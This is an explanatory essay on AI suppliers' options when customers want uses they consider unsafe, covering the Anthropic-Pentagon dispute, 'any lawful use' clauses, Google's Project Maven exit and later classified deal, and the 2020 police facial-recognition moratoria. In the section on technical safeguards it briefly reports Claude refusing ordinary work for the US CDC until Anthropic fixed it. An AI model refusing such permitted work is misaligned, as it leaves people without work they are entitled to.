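# Whether AI companies should leave a market rather than accept uses they consider unsafe

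## What a supplier can do when it objects to a use

A general-purpose AI model can be put to many uses. An office might buy a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text that can summarise, sort, translate and draft) to rank customer emails by urgency. An intelligence agency can give the same model intercepted messages and ask which senders deserve a closer look, and a military staff can give it field reports and ask for a ranked list of targets. The three tasks are nearly the same, but they differ in whose messages the model reads and what happens to the people it ranks highest.

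In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, explains that US military intelligence picks up Americans' messages when it monitors foreign targets, because communications run through global networks. The military also buys location and financial records from data brokers, who do not separate Americans from anyone else. Running a language model across all this data produces analysis of Americans, whether or not anyone intends it. On targeting, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites a Washington Post report that Claude, the model made by the US company Anthropic, was generating proposed targets in the American campaign in Iran. The military used Claude through Maven, a system run by the defence software firm Palantir.

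Companies that build or host AI have to decide what to do when a customer wants to use it in a way they consider unsafe or wrong. Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) have all faced such decisions since 2018, mostly over sales to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies. They have responded quite differently, and Google has changed its position.

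### Exit and voice

The usual terms for a supplier's choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book on how people react when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He was thinking mainly of customers and members, but the terms also apply to a supplier that objects to how its product would be used. A supplier exits by declining or giving up a sale, a customer or a whole market. It uses voice by staying on as supplier and trying to change the customer's conduct through argument, negotiation or contract terms. Hirschman thought the two partly compete. In a failing public school, for example, the parents who care most about quality move their children first and leave nobody inside to press for improvement. But he also held that a credible threat to leave can strengthen voice, since the other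 side then has something to lose by not listening. The threat works only if the supplier could withstand the loss of business and the customer would be worse off without it. A supplier with several eager competitors is unlikely to meet the second condition, which is one reason replaceability (the degree to which another supplier would provide the same thing) matters so much in these disputes.

### The options, from mildest to most severe

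1. Sell without limits. The supplier gives up no revenue and prevents nothing that the law and the customer's own rules would not prevent anyway. It may pay in other ways, through a share of responsibility for what follows and through trouble with its staff. According to Fortune (2026), close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against a deal that opened the company's models to "any lawful purpose" on classified military networks.

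2. Sell and argue from inside. This costs staff time and some goodwill, and it prevents a use only when the customer comes round. How far the customer will listen is the difficulty. As Tillipman recounts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his employees that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) would hear the company's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas.

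3. Sell under a usage policy, meaning rules the customer accepts about what it may not do with the model. The supplier loses the customers who will not sign and has to pay for enforcement. The policy restrains customers who keep their word or who fear losing access.

4. Negotiate exceptions for one customer. Anthropic reserves the right to do this for governments in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. A tailored contract saves a sale that the general rules would block, and it prevents only what is still on the list. It also invites the next customer to ask for the same.

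5. Add technical safeguards, features of the model or its hosting that can block or detect a use without relying on the customer's promise. They take engineering work, and they get in the way of legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A safeguard can stop a use that the customer is determined to attempt.

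6. Restrict who may buy, by country, by ownership or by vetting. The supplier turns away whole classes of customers, most of them presumably harmless. Anthropic limits the regions it serves and runs verification programmes through which approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can get looser safeguards. Restrictions keep out buyers who cannot find a way round them, and unauthorised resale is the obvious way round (Anthropic forbids it).

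7. End one service and keep the rest of the account, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit. The supplier loses part of its revenue from the customer. The use stops on that supplier's systems, and the customer may move the work elsewhere.

8. Refuse the contract, or let it lapse. In 2018, after staff protests, Google chose not to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The supplier forgoes the contract and perhaps later ones as well. It keeps its own product out of the project; whether the project goes ahead depends on who else will take the work.

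9. Leave the market, for instance by ending all sales of a product to police forces. This costs the most revenue and also whatever influence the supplier had as an insider. It prevents every direct use of the product by that class of customer, including the uses the supplier would have been happy to support.

The more severe options on this list are not reliably more effective. A safeguard in the middle of the list may block a use outright, while a refusal near the bottom may only send the customer to a competitor. Companies also combine the options. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Two months later, Google signed the classified deal that its employees had opposed.

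### Promises and safeguards

A supplier can ask customers to promise to avoid certain uses. Anthropic's general policy, for example, forbids tracking people without their consent through their location, communications or associations. It also forbids use for facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management, and for developing or operating weapons software, including targeting and fire control. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, suspend or end the customer's access. Separate real-time safeguards can block individual outputs.

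The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, only some of which exist on Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. In the commercial version, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and has customers agree to the usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot read, and it cannot intervene. The military usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.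 The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

A contractual promise depends on the customer's willingness to keep it, and the supplier can seek a remedy only after a breach. A supplier to the US government seems even less protected, on Tillipman's account. Under the standard federal rules, a contractor in a dispute must typically keep performing and seek relief later, usually in money. Many AI deals appear to use a more flexible contract, the "other transaction" agreement, which gives a supplier only the dispute rights it managed to negotiate. The supplier can terminate if the contract allows, but by then the use it objected to has already happened. Even termination may be unavailable in wartime. Tillipman cites reporting that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude running until it had a replacement.

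A supplier can gain a legal remedy by having its contract restate rights that the law already protects. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman points out that a company generally could not sue over a violation of other people's constitutional rights, but if the contract restates those rights as a condition, the company can treat the violation as a breach of its own agreement.

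Technical safeguards act when a request is made. A supplier can train the model to refuse, or use classifiers, which are separate programs that scan prompts or outputs and flag or block certain kinds. Both probably work best when the prohibited content is recognisable from the text alone, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Mass domestic surveillance, the bulk collection or analysis of information about a country's own residents without individual suspicion, is harder to detect. A request to summarise forty messages looks much the same whether they come from a complaints inbox or a wiretap, and the scale of the surveillance may only be visible across millions of requests.

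Safeguards are also negotiable, and a filter that the customer can have loosened is not much stronger than a promise. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms in its Pentagon contract, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

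### What the supplier can see

To enforce a usage policy, a supplier must know something about how its model is used. When customers reach the model through the supplier's own servers, the supplier can learn a great deal without reading any prompts. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, describes how ordinary use leaves records such as patterns of refusals, abandoned tasks, and a burst of activity at one agency. Much of the information that could expose misuse can also reveal an agency's priorities and the gaps in its capabilities, so governments have good reason to keep it from suppliers. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's main civilian purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause that would let AI contractors use government data only for performing the contract, for support, and for purposes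 an official has approved in writing. Under that clause, a supplier that wanted to search usage records for forbidden uses might have to argue that the search counted as performing the contract.

A supplier can see almost nothing of how its model is used on classified systems. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in military deployments ends when it hands over the model, either to the department or to a main contractor. After that, the company cannot see the prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the cloud providers and the department then test before it is used in operations. Anthropic therefore cannot sabotage a system in the middle of an operation, which was one of the government's stated fears. It also cannot directly find out that a customer has crossed a red line (a use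 the company says it will not permit at any price), and would have to rely on the customer, a contractor or the press to tell it.

Resellers and cloud hosts put more distance between a developer and the use of its model. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025, and Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, identifies Palantir as the main route by which Anthropic's models reach the UK Ministry of Defence. Tillipman explains that in such arrangements one contract binds the developer and the integrator (the firm that builds the model into a larger product) and another binds the integrator and the government. The developer's own agreement with the government, if it has one, may not determine how the model is used in the field. Anthropic's general policy covers people who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers,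 but Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, speaking to Hendrix, doubted that the company could monitor this in practice. She asked what it would do if it discovered that its model was built into most of the country's licence-plate readers, or had become the preferred software of its largest data brokers.

A supplier can try to monitor how a customer uses its model by keeping control of the hosting. OpenAI says its Pentagon deployment runs only in the cloud, with classifiers it can update and its own security-cleared staff involved, and that this lets it "independently verify" that the customer respects its red lines. If this description is accurate, OpenAI has more practical leverage than a usage policy alone would give it. How much more depends on whether the government can order OpenAI to remove a filter, and the relevant contract terms are not public.

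### What an "any lawful use" clause changes

When the US government buys commercial software, it normally starts from the seller's standard terms, including any restrictions on use. Tillipman stresses in Washington Technology that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a departure from this practice for AI, giving the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the customer use the product for anything the law allows, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it.

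An "any lawful use" clause leaves a usage policy with almost no effect. The supplier can no longer ban legal uses, and its bans on illegal ones add little beyond the breach claim described above. The clause also changes who interprets the limits. Under a usage policy, the supplier can decide that a project counts as mass surveillance and object. Under "any lawful use", the question is whether the project is legal, and the government's own lawyers answer it first, often with nobody else able to check at the time. The clause may also affect technical safeguards. Hegseth's memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Tillipman reads this as covering refusals and filters as well as contract terms.

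The Pentagon wants the clause because, in its view, a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses is a private company deciding which lawful operations may go ahead. Anthropic accepted most of the change but refused to give up its last two restrictions, and the department ended its relationship with the company.

The clause permits any use the law doesn't forbid, and few laws deal specifically with the disputed uses. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on the phrase, general statutes govern the use of armed force, but the only rules specific to autonomous weapons are the Pentagon's own policies, chiefly Directive 3000.09. The department can rewrite a directive without asking Congress. On surveillance, Duffy noted that an agency can buy personal data from brokers, pool it and analyse it "within a purely lawful framework". Toh argued that large-scale AI analysis of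 Americans' data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, though neither the Supreme Court nor Congress has dealt with it directly. He also doubted that autonomous targeting could comply with the laws of war. If he is right, "any lawful use" excludes a good deal, but only once a court or Congress has confirmed it.

A contract can say how a system should not be used and still deny the supplier a veto. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing The Information, reports that under Google's contract the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The same contract denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The first passage therefore seems more like a statement of shared intent than a limit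 Google could enforce.

Early in 2026 the GSA also drafted terms for civilian contracts that would have required suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence "for any lawful Government purpose", Tech Policy Press reported. The law firm Jenner & Block warned contractors that the draft would override their commercial terms where the two conflicted. Tillipman judged that the June revision corrected much of the overreach. Congress could set limits of its own, and contracts that rely on the law for their limits would then become stricter. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a more modest proposal, which would have the defense secretary create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

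## Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and return to military work

American military drones record far more video than analysts have time to watch. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary and worried about China's progress in military AI, set up Project Maven to see whether software could do some of the watching. The programme started with about $70 million and focused first on computer vision, which uses machine learning to recognise objects in images. People had labelled about 150,000 images by hand by the end of 2017, and developers trained models on them. The models could then flag objects in new footage for a human analyst. Maven's leaders presented it as an aid to human decisions, not an autonomous weapon, though an analyst's findings could clearly feed into a decision to strike.

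In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven that let the Defense Department use Google's AI tools on drone footage. The contract's estimated value was only about $9 million, but Google hoped for much more. According to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the deal was part of a major push by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to sell cloud services to the government.

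### The 2018 protest

Most of Google's staff learned about Maven in March 2018, when the news site Gizmodo reported on it. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They included dozens of senior engineers, according to Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. In the letter, reproduced in South Asia Citizens Wire's *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war* (2018), the employees asked Google to cancel the project immediately, and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Their reasons were partly moral and partly commercial, since they thought the contract put users' trust in Google at risk.

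By May, signatures had reached nearly 4,000, and Fortune (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported about a dozen resignations. These were a tiny share of Google's workforce, but Gizmodo (2018) described them as the company's first known mass resignations over a business decision.

On Friday 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract. She seems to have given two explanations. *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*, from BuzzFeed News, quotes her pointing out that the contract had always been for 18 months. According to Gizmodo's sources, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she also said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today. Neither explanation was an admission that the work was wrong. Employees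 had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it continued the project until March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had made no commitment to forgo other military AI contracts.

### What the AI Principles excluded

The second request got a partial answer a week later, when Google published its AI Principles. Most of the document consists of seven general objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. The part that mattered for military work was a list of four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

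- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where the risk of harm was material, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks);
- weapons, and anything else whose main purpose or use is to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury;
- tools that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms";
- systems built for ends that conflict with human rights or with broadly recognised principles of international law.

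Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It therefore withdrew from certain uses but stayed in the military market.

The list would not clearly have excluded Maven itself. A program that finds vehicles in video does not have injury as its principal purpose, but it arguably does "directly facilitate" injury if the military uses it in targeting. Google would decide, and the principles do not define the "internationally accepted norms" on surveillance. Google also listed factors it would weigh when judging a possible use, including whether the technology was unique or more generally available, so replaceability was part of its test from the beginning.

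The principles had some effect that autumn, when Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Turner (2026) credits the principles with this decision in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay about his resignation from Google's AI laboratory. Google gave them as one reason at the time, but it also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might well have lost anyway.

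### Maven without Google

Palantir took over Google's part of the work. The contractor ECS Federal, which had led Maven's AI integration since 2017, stayed on, and the defence start-up Anduril joined in 2018. Amazon and Microsoft also contributed, and at least 21 private companies have worked on the programme. Its funding reached $221 million in the 2020 fiscal year, about three times the starting budget.

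By 2022 the system was processing captured enemy material, maritime intelligence and publicly available information as well as drone video. Military staff use an interface called the Maven Smart System, which shows all this on one map. Yellow outlines mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places the military must not strike. Operators can approve or reject proposed targets, rank the approved ones, and send their decisions directly to a weapons system. By 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used 179 data sources. According to press reports, computer vision raised the number of targets the system could process in a day from under 100 to about 1,000, and language models then raised it to 5,000.

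The Pentagon says Maven supported air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending ceiling on the Maven Smart System from $480 million to $1.3 billion, and NATO bought its own version that spring. By the Iran campaign of 2026 the system was running on language models, including Claude, which the Pentagon later moved to replace.

The budgets show no sign that Google's departure slowed any of this. Google gave nine months' notice, and the department had other suppliers. Maven's early models may have been worse without Google's engineers, who were among the best in the world at computer vision, but I know of no public comparison that could settle this.

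When Google left Project Maven, the work moved to a company that specialises in defence software, and the Google employees who had objected to the project lost whatever say they had in how the system developed.

### The way back

Google returned to military work in steps, beginning while its 2018 principles were still in force. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to build data centres in Israel and provide cloud services to its public bodies. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities, so Google in effect gave up its right to exit. A Google spokesperson told Time that the work was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind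 Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes Nimbus as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers. Even if Google's description of the purpose is right, a supplier that has promised not to cut off any government body has little means of holding the customer to that purpose.

In December 2022 the Pentagon picked Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. It replaced an earlier contract that Google had dropped out of bidding for in 2018.

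Staff protests continued, but management now responded differently. In April 2024, employees opposed to Nimbus protested at offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, with sit-ins that lasted nearly ten hours. Google fired 28 of them (Alba and Love, 2024). Pichai then wrote to staff that Google was a business and not a place "to attempt to use the company as a personal platform" (Fortune, 2024).

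Google rewrote its AI principles on 4 February 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had removed the wording on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, explained the change in a company blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that companies could now rely on frameworks published by the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, with companies and governments working together to support national security.

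The point about general-purpose technology has some force. It is fairly easy to decide whether a custom-built drone program is a weapon, but much harder to decide this about a model that summarises documents for millions of customers. That seems like a reason to rewrite the exclusions for general-purpose models, and Google could still have ruled out projects whose whole purpose was to build a weapon. Only the argument from competition favours military work. People who accept it will think the 2018 pledge was a mistake from the start or had become one.

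In place of the list, Google promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". Google had already promised in 2018 to weigh benefits against risks in its AI work generally, but it had also ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance whatever the benefits. According to Turner, Hassabis later told staff that the principles "haven't changed". Turner says they had, and a comparison of the two texts confirms it.

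In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In December 2025 Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for the department's staff, with Google's Gemini as its first model. He said its uses included research, formatting documents and analysing video or imagery. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported that Gemini agents would start automating routine jobs across the department's workforce of three million. The agents would run on unclassified networks at first, but the department was already in talks with Google about using them on classified ones.

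### The classified contract of April 2026

Google signed a deal on 27 April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended an existing $200 million contract and gave the Pentagon access through an API, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to the model.

The contract reportedly gives Google no veto, and its sentence on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons uses the words "should not". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, doubts that this sentence has any legal force, because "should not" creates no enforceable obligation, whereas "shall not" would. Quoted in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, he also reads the contract as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that interferes with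 a lawful use. If he is right, Google gave up both the contractual limit and the technical one. Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, both told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the terms looked weaker than OpenAI's.

Google publicly defended the contract as joining a consensus, saying in a statement carried by the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) that it was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security. A spokesperson told The Decoder that the contract extended an agreement from the previous November, and that Google remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Refusing also carried a risk for Google,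 which does a great deal of business with the government, because the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar language.

Google could also point to the $100 million drone swarm contest it had left in February after an ethics review. Turner concedes that this review was effective, but objects that such a review can only work when Google knows a project's purpose. The swarm contest was clearly about weapons. Under a classified contract for any lawful purpose, the customer chooses the uses later and has no duty to report them, so Google's reviewers have no specific use to assess. This seems to me an accurate description of the reported terms, and it means that the 2025 weighing test is least useful for the projects with the highest stakes.

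### The protest of 2026

Some employees had expected the deal. In late February, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis, Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures. Dean and Hassabis had both signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

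Turner also spent his holiday writing a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts and could have delayed a deal by up to ten days. Management could have overruled it, but would have had to disclose this to the company's AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who, according to Turner, never evaluated it. Turner is not a neutral witness, but another DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly said to staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, which matches what Turner says they told him.

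The open letter to Pichai became public, with roughly 600 signatures, on the day Google signed the deal. The signatories wanted Google to refuse all classified work because they believed no other policy could guarantee that the company would avoid such harms. Staff learned of the deal from the press. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in an internal newsletter from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who supported the "consensus" on lawful use but did not mention a contract. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, roughly a quarter of the 2018 total.

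Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven in 2018, told Fortune that staff had lost influence partly because layoffs had made them easier to replace and harder to organise. She said Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder for objectors to find each other. Google could calm its staff in 2018 by letting a $9 million contract run out, but to satisfy them in 2026 it would have had to defy a department that was punishing another supplier for doing so.

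Several employees left Google. Turner resigned, and in June a Google director did too, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass", according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Dean had left by early August, though Turner notes that no public evidence links Dean's departure to the contract. In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned over Google's American and Israeli military contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, had left earlier that month. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese summary of a BBC report, quotes Kirsch's view that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified settings. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI Principles, and that staff have safe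 channels for raising concerns.

### Did the exit fail?

The 2018 exit can be seen as a failure. The employees wanted to keep AI out of drone targeting, but Maven went ahead and grew into a much more powerful targeting system. Eight years later, Google was selling the Pentagon a far more capable technology on looser terms.

The more generous reading is that the exit established a norm that held for nearly seven years, from June 2018 to February 2025. Google stayed out of weapons work that it might otherwise have bid for. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and worried that it might withdraw again.

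This norm was narrow, though. It bound only Google, and Microsoft said as early as October 2018 that it would sell AI to the Pentagon. It did not stop Google from taking the Nimbus contract, which barred the company from cutting off government bodies. Google's management could repeal the norm with a blog post. No outsider could enforce it, and the employees who had won it were by then less able to defend it.

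The first reading is correct about what happened to Maven, and the second is correct about Google's own conduct for a few years. That has some value to anyone who thinks a company is responsible for what it builds, whatever its competitors do.

Google's exit from Maven left some Pentagon officials still distrustful in 2026. That should have strengthened Google's negotiating position, since they believed it might leave. Yet less than six weeks after their distrust was reported, Google signed without obtaining any limit that Bullock considers enforceable. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "any lawful use", and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told reporters that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. By 1 May the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations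 Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), so it could have managed without Google.

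## IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stop selling facial recognition to police

Google left a single military project. In June 2020 its competitors IBM, Amazon and Microsoft went further and stopped selling an entire product, facial recognition software, to police, all within four days. The software turns a photograph of a face into a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for known faces and returns the closest matches, each with a score. Police mostly use it to identify people in security camera footage by searching a database of booking photographs.

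On 25 May a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, during an arrest, and protests against police violence spread across the United States. By then, civil liberties groups had been campaigning for about two years against the sale of facial recognition to police.

### Three statements in four days

IBM acted first, on Monday 8 June. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* reported that IBM would also stop developing the technology. Krishna opposed the use of any vendor's facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should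 use the technology, as quoted in CRN's *Arvind Krishna*. IBM set no end date or condition for its withdrawal, but because the statement covered only "general purpose" software, the company could still build custom systems.

Amazon followed on Wednesday with a post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Rekognition is Amazon's image analysis service, and the moratorium covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". Amazon exempted organisations such as Thorn and Marinus Analytics, which use Rekognition to help find trafficking victims and missing children. Amazon hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

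In 2020, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". He added that Microsoft had no US police customers for the technology at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Microsoft's written version of the pledge, quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*, asked for a "strong" national law, and Microsoft would presumably decide for itself whether a law was strong enough.

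None of the three gave up much revenue. Microsoft was not selling facial recognition to police, and CNBC reported that the technology brought IBM little money. Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its searches in 2019, according to the Washington Post. Some advocacy groups dismissed Amazon's pause as a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

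### The evidence on accuracy

Much of the earlier campaign rested on a study of a related technology. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lighter types and the three darker ones. They ran the programs in April and May 2017 and counted how often each gave the wrong label:

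| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (China) | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rates, between 6% and 12%, hid most of this disparity. European parliaments tended to publish sharper photographs, which could have explained it, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose pictures were of consistent quality and showed people of every skin type. The pattern held in those pictures, where every mistake Microsoft's program made was on a darker-skinned woman.

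Buolamwini and a co-author repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The repeat test also included Amazon's software, which mislabelled 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, disputed the method in January 2019 in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He mainly argued that guessing a person's sex (facial analysis) and matching a face to an identity (facial recognition) are different features built on different technology, so errors in one don't measure errors in the other. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, made the same objection. Wood also wrote that the researchers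 had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not disclosed their confidence threshold, the score below which a user discards a result. Amazon recommended a threshold of 99% for police work. At that setting, its own test of parliamentary photographs against a million other images produced no false matches.

The complaint about thresholds was partly justified. After its update, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the second audit found 17.0%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. Thresholds also explain part of an earlier dispute, this one about face matching. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of all 535 members of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to people in arrest photographs, as Gizmodo's *Amazon Accidentally Makes Rock-Solid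 Case for Not Giving Its Face Recognition Tech* describes. The ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%.

But a recommended threshold protects people only if the police apply it. The Washington County sheriff's office told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reported that researchers including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio responded to the distinction between facial analysis and facial recognition by saying that bias in one system was cause for concern about the other.

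The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, largely settled the matter in December 2019 by directly testing face matching in 189 algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white. The gap varied widely between algorithms.

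The error rates from 2017 and 2018 are for products that have long since been replaced. In NIST's later tests, which searched for good portrait photographs in a gallery of 12 million people, the best algorithms fail to rank the right person first in only about one search in a thousand. False matches still occur more often for some groups than for others, and NIST publishes the differences for each algorithm. Police often search with images much worse than a portrait, so the technology is probably less accurate in police use than in these tests.

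Improving accuracy resolves only one of the objections. Buolamwini began her reply to Amazon by saying that even the most accurate system could be abused. A system that makes no mistakes is better at tracking people at a protest.

### The suppliers police already had

Two weeks after the withdrawals, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported the first publicly known wrongful arrest in America based on a false face match. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 for a shoplifting he did not commit. The search used software from the contractor DataWorks Plus, with algorithms from the Japanese company NEC and the American firm Rank One Computing. Hill called the pledges by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft "largely symbolic", since police bought mainly from specialists like those Detroit used.

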